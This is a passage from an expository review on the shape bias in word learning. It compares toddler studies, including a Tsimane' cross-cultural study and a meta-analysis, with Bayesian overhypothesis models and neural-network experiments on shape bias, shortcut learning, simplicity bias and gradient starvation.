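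Children's experience also depends on where they grow up. The Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, farm and forage, and have fewer manufactured goods around them than people in the United States. In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues suspected that this would matter, because cups and toothbrushes keep their shape while their colour and material vary, but colour and material can be just as important as shape for identifying a plant or a fruit.

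Each participant heard a new name for a solid object and chose among three others, one matching it in shape, one in material and one in colour. The children in the two places were about five and a half years old on average. Sixty per cent of the 30 American children chose the shape match, compared with 32 per cent of the 37 Tsimane' children. Among adults, the figures were 69 and 46 per cent. In two further experiments, Tsimane' children mostly avoided an object that had nothing in common with the named one, so they had probably understood the task. The interpreters had also found the instructions clear during early trials, but did not agree that the object with the same shape was the right answer.

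Jara-Ettinger and colleagues did not measure how many artefacts the children handled or what their parents talked about, so the difference could come from the objects around them, their vocabulary or cultural habits. Grammar may also have contributed. The experimenters used a Tsimane' number word meant to show that the name applied to a whole object, but many speakers also accept this word before names for substances. The American adults saw photographs online, while the Tsimane' adults saw real objects. FORRT's *The origins of the shape bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, with American adults only. They favoured shape overall, but the result depended on which object they saw first.

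The cross-cultural difference makes it unlikely that the strength of the shape bias is fixed at birth, but it does not show that children learn the bias from names. Tsimane' children might hear fewer nouns for things alike in shape, which would fit the attentional account. Or they might have learned from handling plants and tools that shape is only one of several clues to what a thing is, which would fit the account based on kinds.

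### Seventy-one studies together

The procedure affects the outcome so much that no single experiment can show how strong the shape bias is. Abdelrahim and Frank (2024) combined results from multiple experiments in a meta-analysis, *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and main methods in advance.

The analysis covered 71 studies and found a clear overall preference for shape, of about 0.55 standard deviations, but results varied widely between studies. An estimated 95 per cent of that variation (I² = 0.95) reflects real differences between the studies rather than the chance variation that comes from testing a limited number of children. According to the preprint, differences in procedure, and perhaps publication bias, explain the variation better than any of the theoretical factors the analysis could test.

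One of those factors was age. If children learn the bias as they learn nouns, it should grow stronger, at least in the early years. Abdelrahim and Frank found that a model with the same strength at every age described the data best. This counts against the learning account but doesn't rule it out. Only about one result in nine came from children under two, the age at which the bias is supposed to appear. Experimenters may also give younger children easier tasks, which would hide growth in comparisons between studies. Vocabulary would be a better measure of experience than age, but only 38 of the 486 results included it, too few to analyse. Studies that tested children with different vocabularies on the same task are better evidence on this point, and in those the bias did grow with vocabulary.

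English accounted for 405 of the 486 results in the meta-analysis, so the lack of a significant difference between language groups does not contradict the findings from Bolivia.

Abdelrahim and Frank also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave out others. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which would happen if small studies that found no effect went unpublished. Real differences between the small and large studies could produce the same pattern. Publication bias is still a serious concern for the training experiments, because they had only seven to twelve children in each group, and a laboratory that ran a similar experiment and found no effect might never have published it.

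Kucker and colleagues had already taken a more hopeful view of the variation in 2019. They argued that differences between procedures provide information about how children think, and that researchers should look for an explanation that covers all the results, including those that seem to conflict. This works well when an experimenter deliberately changes one thing, as when Cimpian and Markman's blank sheet showed how much a forced choice had contributed. It works less well across 71 studies that differ in many ways at once, because defenders of almost any theory can find a difference in procedure to explain away an inconvenient result.

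### What this means for the toddler analogy

The evidence supports a narrower version of the claim that children learn the shape bias from names. Well-chosen names can make the bias appear earlier in typical English-learning toddlers, but the same kind of lesson does not work for every feature or every child. The lessons also took up only 84 minutes of the children's lives, in seven weekly sessions of twelve minutes, and the rest of what they learned came from parents, toys and picture books.

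A designer who can choose all of a network's training data can make all of it support the intended feature. More often, a designer adds a small set of lessons to a large body of data that already favours some other feature. If Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues are right about the need for such support, a network trained this way may be in much the same position as the toddlers who learned "glitter" and "lotion", and the lessons may not generalize beyond the categories they cover.

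How many lessons a network might need depends on who is right in the dispute about kinds. If toddlers learn only an association between names and shape, a network that picks up associations might learn the same thing from similar examples. If toddlers already expect nouns to name kinds, they only had to learn what to look for from the four pairs of toys. A network that starts without this expectation would have to learn it too, and might need far more than four categories.

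Comparisons between children and networks also have to use the same kind of test. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, point out that a well-known experiment tested how image networks classify familiar objects when shape and texture conflict, whereas experimenters usually ask children to extend a new name to other objects. If a network labels a cat shape with elephant skin as an elephant, the result shows only which feature the network uses for categories it already knows.

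## How a learner can infer which kind of feature matters

Smith and colleagues used only eight toys to change how 17-month-olds extended new names. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) worked out how much a learner could reasonably conclude from so few examples. They used a Bayesian model, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. The model calculates which conclusions the evidence supports under given starting assumptions and isn't meant to describe how children think. Its results provide a standard for judging both children and neural networks.

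### Bags of marbles

Kemp and colleagues begin with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. A single marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of a bag, but here they can reasonably guess that the rest are black too. The guess rests on what Goodman called an overhypothesis, here the belief that each bag in the stack holds marbles of only one colour. If we think of the bags as categories and the marbles as their members, the overhypothesis is a second-order generalization.

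In the model, each category has its own distribution over the values of a feature. For instance, one bag might be 60 per cent black and 40 per cent white. Beta is the share of each colour across the whole stack of bags, and alpha measures how mixed the bags tend to be. When alpha is close to zero, nearly every bag is all one colour, and when it is large, every bag has roughly the same mixture as the whole stack.

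The learner estimates all of these quantities together from the marbles it has seen. In the model, each bag's proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of proportions) with parameters alpha × beta, and each marble is an independent draw from its bag. For the learner's starting beliefs, Kemp and colleagues gave alpha an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which slightly favours uniform bags, and treated all values of beta as equally likely.

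The model has a separate alpha for each feature of an object. A learner with a shape bias has inferred a low alpha for shape and higher alphas for colour and texture.

### What four pairs of toys reveal

A simplified example shows how quickly a learner can infer alpha. Suppose there are ten equally likely shapes, and the learner is deciding whether alpha is 0.1, which makes each category nearly uniform in shape, or 10, which gives each category a mix of shapes.

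Before it sees any member of a category, the learner reasons as if it had already seen alpha imaginary members, spread evenly over the ten shapes. That makes 0.1·alpha imaginary members of each shape. The first real member adds 1 to the count for its own shape and 1 to the total, so the chance that a second member has the same shape is

(0.1·alpha + 1) / (alpha + 1).

This comes to 1.01/1.1, or 0.92, when alpha is 0.1, and to 2/11, or 0.18, when alpha is 10. A matching pair is therefore about five times as likely if categories are uniform. The evidence from separate categories multiplies:

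| Observation | Chance if alpha = 0.1 | Chance if alpha = 10 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair matches | 0.92 | 0.18 | 5 to 1 for uniform |
| Four pairs match | 0.71 | 0.0011 | 650 to 1 for uniform |
| One pair differs | 0.08 | 0.82 | 10 to 1 for mixed |
| Four pairs differ | 0.00004 | 0.45 | 10,000 to 1 for mixed |

In the toddlers' lessons, all four pairs matched in shape and differed in colour and texture. If there were also ten possible colours and ten textures, a learner who began with no preference between the hypotheses would now be almost sure that categories are uniform in shape and mixed in the other two features.

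The learner can apply this to a fifth category after a single example. It assigns a probability of 0.92 to another member having the same shape, but only 0.18 to it having the same colour. In the usual three-way choice, the object that matches only in shape is about 50 times as likely to come from the new category as the one that matches only in colour.

Real learners have more than two hypotheses to choose from, and the full model considers every positive value of alpha. If the ten values of each feature stay equally likely, the model initially gives a 64 per cent probability that a second member will match the first. The four pairs raise this to about 82 per cent for shape and lower it to about 41 per cent for colour, a much weaker preference for shape than in the example. When Kemp and colleagues gave their model data based on the toddlers' lessons, it favoured the shape match for both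 trained and new categories, slightly more strongly for the trained ones. The children's choices followed the same pattern.

To show that the estimate of alpha was responsible, Kemp and colleagues ran a version that could learn about individual bags but kept alpha and beta fixed. Both versions were trained on ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, and then on one black marble from a new bag. The full model predicted that the new bag would be 99 per cent black. The fixed version predicted 75 per cent, and would have predicted the same if the earlier bags had each contained a mix of colours, because what it learned about those bags did not affect its predictions about new ones.

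The calculation relies on assumptions that Kemp and colleagues built into the model. They specified which features exist and allowed each to have more values than appeared in training, so the model could recognize a new shape as a kind of shape. If a green marble comes out of a new bag, for example, a learner who believes that each bag is uniform in colour will expect more green marbles, but one who believes that each bag is either all black or all white will have no basis for predicting the next one. An image network receives only pixels, so it has to learn that shape is a feature at all.

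The model's input also specifies which objects belong together, so the model predicts that toddlers who heard no names should have developed a shape bias too, as long as they understood that each pair was a category. They did not develop one, and Kemp and colleagues suggest that they may not have understood the pairs as categories. An experimenter could test this explanation by telling toddlers that two toys are the same kind of thing without naming them.

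### Which examples teach the rule best

The model also suggests how a teacher should divide a limited number of examples among categories. A single member gives no evidence of how uniform its category is, because there is nothing to compare it with. A second member provides the first evidence, and further members add less than a pair from a new category. Kemp and colleagues checked this by dividing 64 marbles among different numbers of uniform bags. The model's confidence that bags in general are uniform was highest with two marbles from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model had strong evidence about those two bags but little about others. One marble from each of 64 bags provided no evidence about uniformity.

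In another simulation, the model learned about categories in general before it learned much about any particular one. Its data were two marbles from each of 32 bags. Twenty-two pairs were mixed, five were all black and five were all white. Two marbles were too few to establish the proportions in any one bag, but together the pairs were good evidence that bags tend to be mixed. This casts some doubt on Smith and colleagues' four-step account, in which children learn particular categories before the general rule.

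The model has no advice about order, because it multiplies the evidence from its examples and so reaches the same conclusion in any order.

### Separate rules for solids and substances

A child who extended every name by shape would be wrong about sand and milk. Kemp and colleagues therefore built a second version of the model that can sort categories into groups, each with its own alphas and betas. The number of groups isn't fixed in advance, but the model starts with a preference for few. It was trained on two examples from each of two solid categories, whose members matched in shape, and two non-solid categories, whose members matched in material. It sorted the categories into solids and non-solids, then extended new solid categories by shape and new non-solid ones by material.

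Neural networks can learn a similar distinction. A network has no explicit alpha, and training only adjusts the strength of the connections between simple units. In *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds* (2005), Colunga and Smith trained a small network that strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time. They wanted to know whether such simple learning could produce a rule about categories in general.

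The network learned 20 words. Ten named solid things, and all examples of a given word had the same shape but random materials. The other ten named non-solid things, and all examples of a given word had the same material but random shapes. Each shape and each material was a string of 12 ones and zeros, and separate units marked an object as solid or non-solid. The network received one new example of each word per pass through the vocabulary, for 100 examples per word.

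Colunga and Smith then presented new objects and compared the activity in the network's hidden layer, the units between the objects and the words. They counted it as a preference for shape if two solid objects with the same shape produced more similar activity than two with the same material. Ten networks, each starting from different random connections, had no preference before training. Afterwards, eight favoured shape for solids and material for non-solids, and the other two learned only one of these preferences.

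Real vocabularies are less regular, so a second experiment used 24 categories that reproduced the proportions and exceptions among 149 early English nouns. The exceptions included non-solid things alike in shape, such as bubbles. All ten networks ended up preferring shape for solids and material for non-solids. However, they had preferred material for non-solids even before training, so only the preference for shape in solids clearly came from the words. The earlier preference arose because Colunga and Smith had given non-solid things a narrower range of shapes, as real puddles and smears have. Two such things differed little in shape, so a shared material made them look alike.

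Because of this accident, the simulation predicted that toddlers who know few names for substances would still extend a new name by material when the substance is in a natural-looking mound or smear, but not when it has a more elaborate shape. Colunga and Smith tested twelve children between 18 and 28 months old with substances such as shaving cream and toothpaste, and found this pattern. The sample is small, but the prediction was new and fairly specific.

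These networks had an easier task than a child does, because the experimenters had already separated shape, material and solidity for them. Colunga and Smith defend this by arguing that infants notice all three before they learn words. They also repeated the first experiment with irrelevant information about size and location added, which left the relevant feature as only a quarter of the input, and got nearly the same result.

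Kemp and colleagues object to how Colunga and Smith measured the preference. Kemp and colleagues' model calculates the probability that an object belongs to a category, while Colunga and Smith measure the network's preference by how similarly it represents two objects. Similarity and category membership often go together, but people sometimes put things that look alike into different categories. The same problem affects many later experiments with networks.

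### The toddlers' lessons for networks

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, adapted the lessons that Smith and colleagues had given toddlers and varied the number of categories and examples. They trained networks to name objects by shape while colour and texture varied at random. They then showed each network a new object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. They counted as the network's choice whichever of the three produced the most similar activity to the new object in the last hidden layer. They considered choosing the shape match in 70 per cent of trials a substantial shape bias, and the toddlers had chosen it about as often.

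The simplest network received 20 ones and zeros for each of the three features. Before training, it chose each of the three matches about equally often. Feinman and Lake also trained a small image network on pictures of random polygons. This network had to extract shape from the pixels but received texture through a separate channel. Before training, it chose the shape match 38 per cent of the time, the colour match 42 per cent and the texture match 20 per cent.

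Each score below is an average over ten training runs:

| Network and lessons | Categories | Examples of each | Total examples | Score with new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, names by shape | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.71 for shape |
| Simple network, names by shape | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.80 for shape |
| Image network, names by shape | 4 | 12 | 48 | 0.70 for shape |
| Image network, names by shape | 8 | 6 | 48 | 0.75 for shape |
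| Image network, names by shape | 32 | 3 | 96 | 0.74 for shape |
| Image network, names by colour | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.73 for colour |

With the total held at 12 or 48 examples, the networks did better with more categories and fewer examples of each. This agrees with Kemp and colleagues' advice, but the image network did no better with 96 examples in 32 categories than with 48 in eight. This is probably because it also had to learn to distinguish shapes, and three polygons per category may be too few for that. Kemp and colleagues' model could already distinguish shapes, so it only had to learn that shape mattered.

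The last row shows that the examples can determine which feature a network favours. The same image network became biased towards shape when the names followed shape and towards colour when they followed colour. It also learned the colour bias from far fewer examples. Colour is more available to this network because a single pixel can reveal an object's colour, while shape depends on the arrangement of many pixels.

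Feinman and Lake compared their figures with the ten categories of 100 examples that Colunga and Smith had used, and with the four categories of two examples that had been enough for the Bayesian model. Colunga and Smith had not looked for the smallest sufficient number, so the comparison may overstate how much data their network needed. The networks are also hard to compare with toddlers, who had already learned a great deal before their lessons began.

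Feinman and Lake also tested whether the bias develops along with vocabulary, as Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith had found in eight children. They trained 20 image networks to name shapes, colours and textures at the same time, with most of the weight on shape. Networks whose shape choices increased more also learned more shape names, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.81 in the children. The correlation doesn't show that the bias speeds up learning, because a network that gets better at recognizing shapes will improve on both measures.

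Two design choices made the lessons easier than most real training. Feinman and Lake kept texture in its own channel because an untrained network already favoured shape when texture was part of the ordinary image, so the network's initial preference depended on how they presented the images. Colour and texture also didn't predict the names, so the networks learned to prefer the only feature that did. The experiment didn't test whether they would still have preferred shape if colour had predicted the names equally well.

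### When the new word is part of the test

Feinman and Lake's networks compared objects but never had to connect a new word with one. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested new words directly in small language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. The models learned from sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which "mundi", "zeppo" and "frell" stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. Each of the 32 nouns had 12 to 16 examples, always with the same shape word but with varying colours and textures.

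With the trained nouns, the models favoured the right shape word over another one every time. With new nouns, they were right about 51 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Cacioli also gave the training data to a version of Kemp and colleagues' model, which inferred an alpha of 0.005, meaning almost perfectly uniform categories. Cacioli concluded that the data contained the rule and the language models had failed to learn it.

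The main test cannot support that conclusion because the models had to pick the shape of the object a new noun named without seeing any example of it. This is like asking a child what shape a dax is before showing them one. Even a learner who is certain that all daxes share a shape can only guess which shape it is.

In a smaller, more informative follow-up, Cacioli put one example sentence about a new noun before the question. The correct shape word's average rank in the models' predictions improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat a recent shape word, but had not connected it with the noun.

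The models may have failed partly because they could hardly tell new nouns apart. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, and these models had never adjusted the numbers for the new nouns. When Cacioli replaced them with the numbers for trained nouns, the models' internal activity distinguished the nouns normally. The failure may therefore reflect how these small models handle unfamiliar words more than whether they can learn which features matter. Cacioli acknowledges that the sentences were also so repetitive that a model could predict much of the text from word position alone.

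### An agent that acts on words

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) inferred a learner's preference from its actions. They trained an agent, a network that chooses actions, in a simulated three-dimensional room. The agent saw two objects and received one word, such as "pencil" or "blue". It earned 10 points for bumping into an object that fitted the word and lost 10 for bumping into the other one.

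Most words were unambiguous, because "pencil" was taught with pencils of any colour and "blue" with blue things of any shape. A few were ambiguous, like "dax" for a learner who has seen only red circles. The agent might learn "dax" only from black pencils, and see no other black objects or pencils in any lesson. In the test, it had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. Shape and colour had predicted "dax" equally well, so any consistent preference had to come from the agent's design or from the other words it had learned.

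Hill and colleagues tried three vocabularies:

| Shape words | Colour words | Preference for ambiguous words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Strongly colour |
| 8 | 8 | Colour |
| 20 | 0 | Shape |

The middle row shows that a learner can still favour colour when its vocabulary is balanced. Hill and colleagues suggest that this happens because the agent receives colour directly in the red, green and blue values of each pixel, but has to construct shape from many pixels. The results also show that the other words an agent learns can overcome this advantage, so the experiment is better evidence for a designer than one in which only shape predicts the answer.

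The agent became notably biased towards shape only after it had learned 20 shape words and no colour words, a much more one-sided vocabulary than a toddler's. This vocabulary had both more shape words and fewer colour words than the balanced one, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Testing an agent with 20 shape words and eight colour words would help to separate the two. The agent also had many lessons with each ambiguous word, unlike a toddler in the usual test, so the experiment doesn't show that it could apply a rule after one example.

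Hill and colleagues tested one deliberate order, in which an agent started with 2 shape words and moved on to 5, 10 and finally 40 as it mastered each set. It learned all 40 sooner than an agent given all of them from the start. But they measured only how fast it learned, not which feature it used for ambiguous words. Feinman and Lake varied the number of examples and the feature that determined the names, and Colunga and Smith varied how closely the vocabulary resembled English. None of them compared different orders of the same examples to see whether the bias changed, so their results are evidence only about the mix of examples.

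### Networks trained on photographs

A network may also learn a preference that nobody set out to teach. ImageNet, long used to train image networks, contains about 1,200 labelled photographs in each of 1,000 categories. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested networks that had learned to classify these photographs.

One test of shape bias gave a network two photographs with different names, one matching a third photograph in shape and the other in colour. The third photograph received the name of whichever was closer to it in the network's internal representation. The shape match was closer 68 per cent of the time on photographs of objects from Linda Smith's laboratory, and 97 per cent of the time on photographs from the web, mostly of unusual objects against a white background. The gap shows how much a bias score depends on the test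 pictures.

Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of the network from different random starting weights. On the laboratory photographs, the average share of shape choices rose from 0.448 at the start of training to 0.628 at the end. The standard deviation across copies at the end was 0.049, and the bias of a single copy also fluctuated during training. Yet all 15 classified ordinary photographs almost equally well, and their accuracy did not predict their bias.

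The bias could also pass from one network to another. Ritter and colleagues used the trained networks to provide input to a second type of network, designed to learn a name from one example. Each network of this second type had nearly the same bias as the one that provided its input, and kept it throughout its own training.

Hill and colleagues attribute the shape bias in these networks to the mix of categories in ImageNet, far more of which depend on shape than on colour. This is plausible, but Ritter and colleagues did not test it by training networks on a different mix. They also compared shape only with colour. Later researchers who compared shape with texture found that networks trained on ImageNet usually classify images by texture.

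### New names for models that have finished training

Vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, can learn a new name from examples in a prompt without changing their weights. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave three such models ambiguous examples. For instance, a green cube might be labelled a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model then had to name a yellow cube. The models moderately favoured shape over colour.

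The preference was usually stronger when the models saw pictures than when they read descriptions of the same objects. When reading descriptions, the models relied more on shape if it was mentioned first, and less if colour was mentioned first. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat word order as a hint about what matters, since people tend to mention important things first. The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, varied between models.

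Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared five models with 30 people. They gave invented names to 90 objects, some familiar and some entirely new, and then altered each object step by step. The models and people rated whether the name still applied on a seven-point scale. Changes to shape lowered the ratings more than changes to texture did, for both models and people. But the models often accepted a name for an altered object when people rejected it.

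These models had acquired a preference that they could apply to a new name after one or a few examples. Neither experiment can show which training data produced this preference, because the researchers tested models that were already trained and did not vary that data.

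## Which features networks prefer without guidance

Feinman and Lake's image network became biased towards colour after six examples, but needed 48 to become about as biased towards shape. When two features predict the answer equally well, a network can end up using the one it becomes biased towards after fewer examples. A designer who wants it to use the other feature has to overcome that preference.

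Without guidance, a network's preference for a feature depends on the feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) and availability (how easily the network can use it). Counting training examples is enough to work out predictivity, but availability also depends on the learner. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* because predictivity alone could not explain which features networks used.

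### A feature three times as large

The effect of availability shows up even in a model with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the two features always agree but the second is three times larger, so the input is (1, 3) and the target is 1. The weights start at zero. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. With a step size of 0.05, training goes like this:

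| Step | Error before the step | Weights after the step | Output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.05, 0.15) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.075, 0.225) | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | (0.0875, 0.2625) | 0.875 |
| Eventually | 0 | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 |

The larger feature's weight grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight adds three times as much to the output, so the feature ends up supplying 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 of the answer. On the conflict item (1, −3), the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the same sign as the larger feature.

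Any weights that satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly, including (1, 0), which ignores the larger feature. The model reached (0.1, 0.3) because it started from zero. A different starting point could have led to other weights.

Adding the example (1, −3) with a target of 1 to the training data would remove the preference, because only the weights (1, 0) would fit both examples, and gradient descent would eventually find them. This explains why Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased. In their data the two features sometimes predicted different labels, so there was one best way to weight them, and a linear model could find it whatever the features' sizes. Networks with even one layer of nonlinear units still relied too much on the more available feature.

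### Simple features that beat better ones

A feature can also be more available because it allows a simpler rule. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to produce networks that use simple rules even when more complex ones would fit as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured this bias using features that differ in how many cuts along a line it takes to separate two classes. The simplest feature takes one cut. A "5-slab" feature, where the classes alternate in five bands, takes four.

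Shah and colleagues gave their networks one simple feature and 49 slab features, each of which predicted the answer perfectly. To see which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which broke its link with the answer. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slabs made no difference. The result was the same with 249 slabs. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, so they were able to learn the slabs.

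In a harder test, the simple feature was right only 95 per cent of the time, while each of many 7-slab features was always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and got about 95 per cent of new examples right, although networks trained on the slabs alone got them all right. The networks trained on both kinds of feature got 98 to almost 100 per cent of their training examples right, probably because they had memorized many of the examples on which the simple feature failed. If so, a few informative examples in a curriculum might not teach the intended feature either, because a network can memorize them as exceptions.

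Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures combining a handwritten digit and a vehicle. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other always had a one and a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digits, although one of them could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. However, a network may learn something about the vehicles without using it in its answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on these pictures attend to the vehicles when researchers keep only the top ranks, the strongest components of what the networks have learned.

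These datasets use extreme contrasts between simple and complex features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, varied the strength of the evidence more gradually. They trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Each string contained an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and a hard one, which required combining several digits. The hard feature predicted the correct label 90 per cent of the time in every condition, while the easy feature's accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless, but preferred the easy feature once it was right 80 per cent of the time, even though the hard one was still more accurate.

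Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, a simple decoder could recover colour from a trained network's internal activity much more accurately than shape. When shape and texture were the two predictors, it recovered shape more accurately. In both cases, the feature that was easier to recover after training had also been easier to recover before it. A designer could therefore make a first guess at a network's default preference by examining it before training. Shape does not always rank above texture, since networks trained on ImageNet photographs usually favour texture.

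### How much predictivity a network gives up

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. They made artificial data with an intended feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that was never more reliable. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size, as in the two-weight example. They measured the resulting bias by comparing each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, because even an ideal learner should make some use of an imperfect but informative shortcut.

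When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. For example, networks had a shortcut bias when the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as large as the intended feature, and deeper networks had a stronger bias.

In a simplified analysis of very wide networks, the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's size and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. The network is therefore more sensitive to a feature with half the μ of another if that feature is more than twice as large. The analysis relies on several approximations, so the rule is only a rough guide to real networks.

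The bias also appeared in pictures. Hermann and colleagues showed an image network a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the answer. The network favoured the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour was the less reliable indicator. This may help explain why networks often classify a photograph by its background, which usually covers more pixels than the object.

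The researchers then used pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The type of bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time, but as the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. This accuracy rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. A designer can therefore weaken a shortcut by making it harder to use, as well as by adding examples in which it fails.

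*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found a similar preference in tasks that depend on texture. Networks often learned from a few low-frequency cues, which vary slowly across an image, even though the many finer cues predicted the answer better.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) suggests that predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice. It found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut became more predictive. Researchers also need to measure availability independently of which features the trained network uses, or the claim that networks use available features becomes circular. They can do this by measuring a feature's size or how easily a decoder can recover it from an untrained network. Simplicity raises a related problem because researchers use several definitions of it that are not equivalent,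 as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes.

Toddlers' early preference for shape over function may have a similar cause, if Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues are right that toddlers perceive shape more easily. Shape is often less available than colour to an image network, so toddlers and networks may start with different preferences because each favours the features it can pick up more easily.

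### How one feature starves another

Gradient starvation is an explanation of why networks often learn an easy feature and then stop, when they could in principle go on to learn a harder one. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general account of networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification.

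Suppose a network is learning to tell daxes from wugs, and colour and shape always agree:

1. At first the network gives each answer a probability of 0.5. With cross-entropy, the error signal from an example is 1 minus the probability of the right answer, so it is also 0.5.
2. This signal strengthens the weights for both features, but those for colour grow faster because colour is more available.
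3. Colour alone soon raises the probability of the right answer to 0.99. The error signal falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of its original strength.
4. The weights for shape depend on the same signal, so they almost stop growing, even though shape predicts the answer perfectly.

Similarly, in the two-weight model, the smaller feature's weight stopped at 0.1 because the larger feature had removed most of the error. If the smaller feature had been the only one, its weight would have grown to 1. Additional ambiguous examples would not have helped, since the model already got them right.

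Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, strengthening one feature reduces a network's final response to another. The proof assumes two classes, two features whose learning interacts, and a very wide network that behaves almost linearly. They also showed the effect in an ordinary small network that classified points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only one coordinate, even after longer training.

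Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from earlier work, in which a network studies a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. The network can get every move right by following the arrows, so training doesn't require it to learn chess. They point out that the harm comes from failing to also learn chess, not from learning about the arrows.

Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs, which stops the network from becoming extremely confident and keeps some of the error signal available for other features. They tested it on sorting handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The colour of a digit matched its label 80 or 90 per cent of the time in training, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test. A normally trained network got 23.7 per cent of the test right, while one trained with the penalty got 68.4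 per cent, close to the 73 per cent of a network trained on grey digits. The network with the penalty had still learned about colour and relied on it when the pictures contained no digit, but the digit usually outweighed colour when both were present.

However, this test doesn't isolate starvation, because colour was more predictive than shape in training as well as easier to learn. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75 per cent of them. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test condition to choose the strength of the penalty, which a designer facing an unknown shortcut could not do.

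In a more realistic task, networks judged whether people in photographs were blond. Only 0.85 per cent of the training pictures showed blond men. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40 to 83 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 95 to 92 per cent. The training data contained enough information to do much better on this group, but ordinary training did not use it.

### Features that a network computes but represents weakly

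Starvation concerns features that a network fails to learn. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied what happens when a network has to learn both an easy feature and a hard one. They trained a small network to report each feature through a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The two features were unrelated, so the network could not use one to predict the other.

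The network learned to output both features perfectly on new examples, yet the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its internal activity. That share kept growing while the network was learning the hard feature. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the examples formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, so someone looking at the plot might wrongly conclude that the network had ignored the hard one.

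Learning order explained part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. A network can also represent a complex feature in more ways than a simple one, so they repeated the analysis counting every pattern of the four relevant inputs. With this broader measure, the gap disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first, but remained large if it had learned both features together. Features present in 10 per cent of examples also had weaker representations than equally difficult ones present in half.

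There were exceptions. In one experiment, ordinary image networks represented colour most strongly, but residual networks, whose extra connections skip over layers, represented shape most strongly. Both kinds learned colour fastest. On another task, with several objects in each picture, the residual networks represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The 2025 review *Representation biases* cites other researchers who found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

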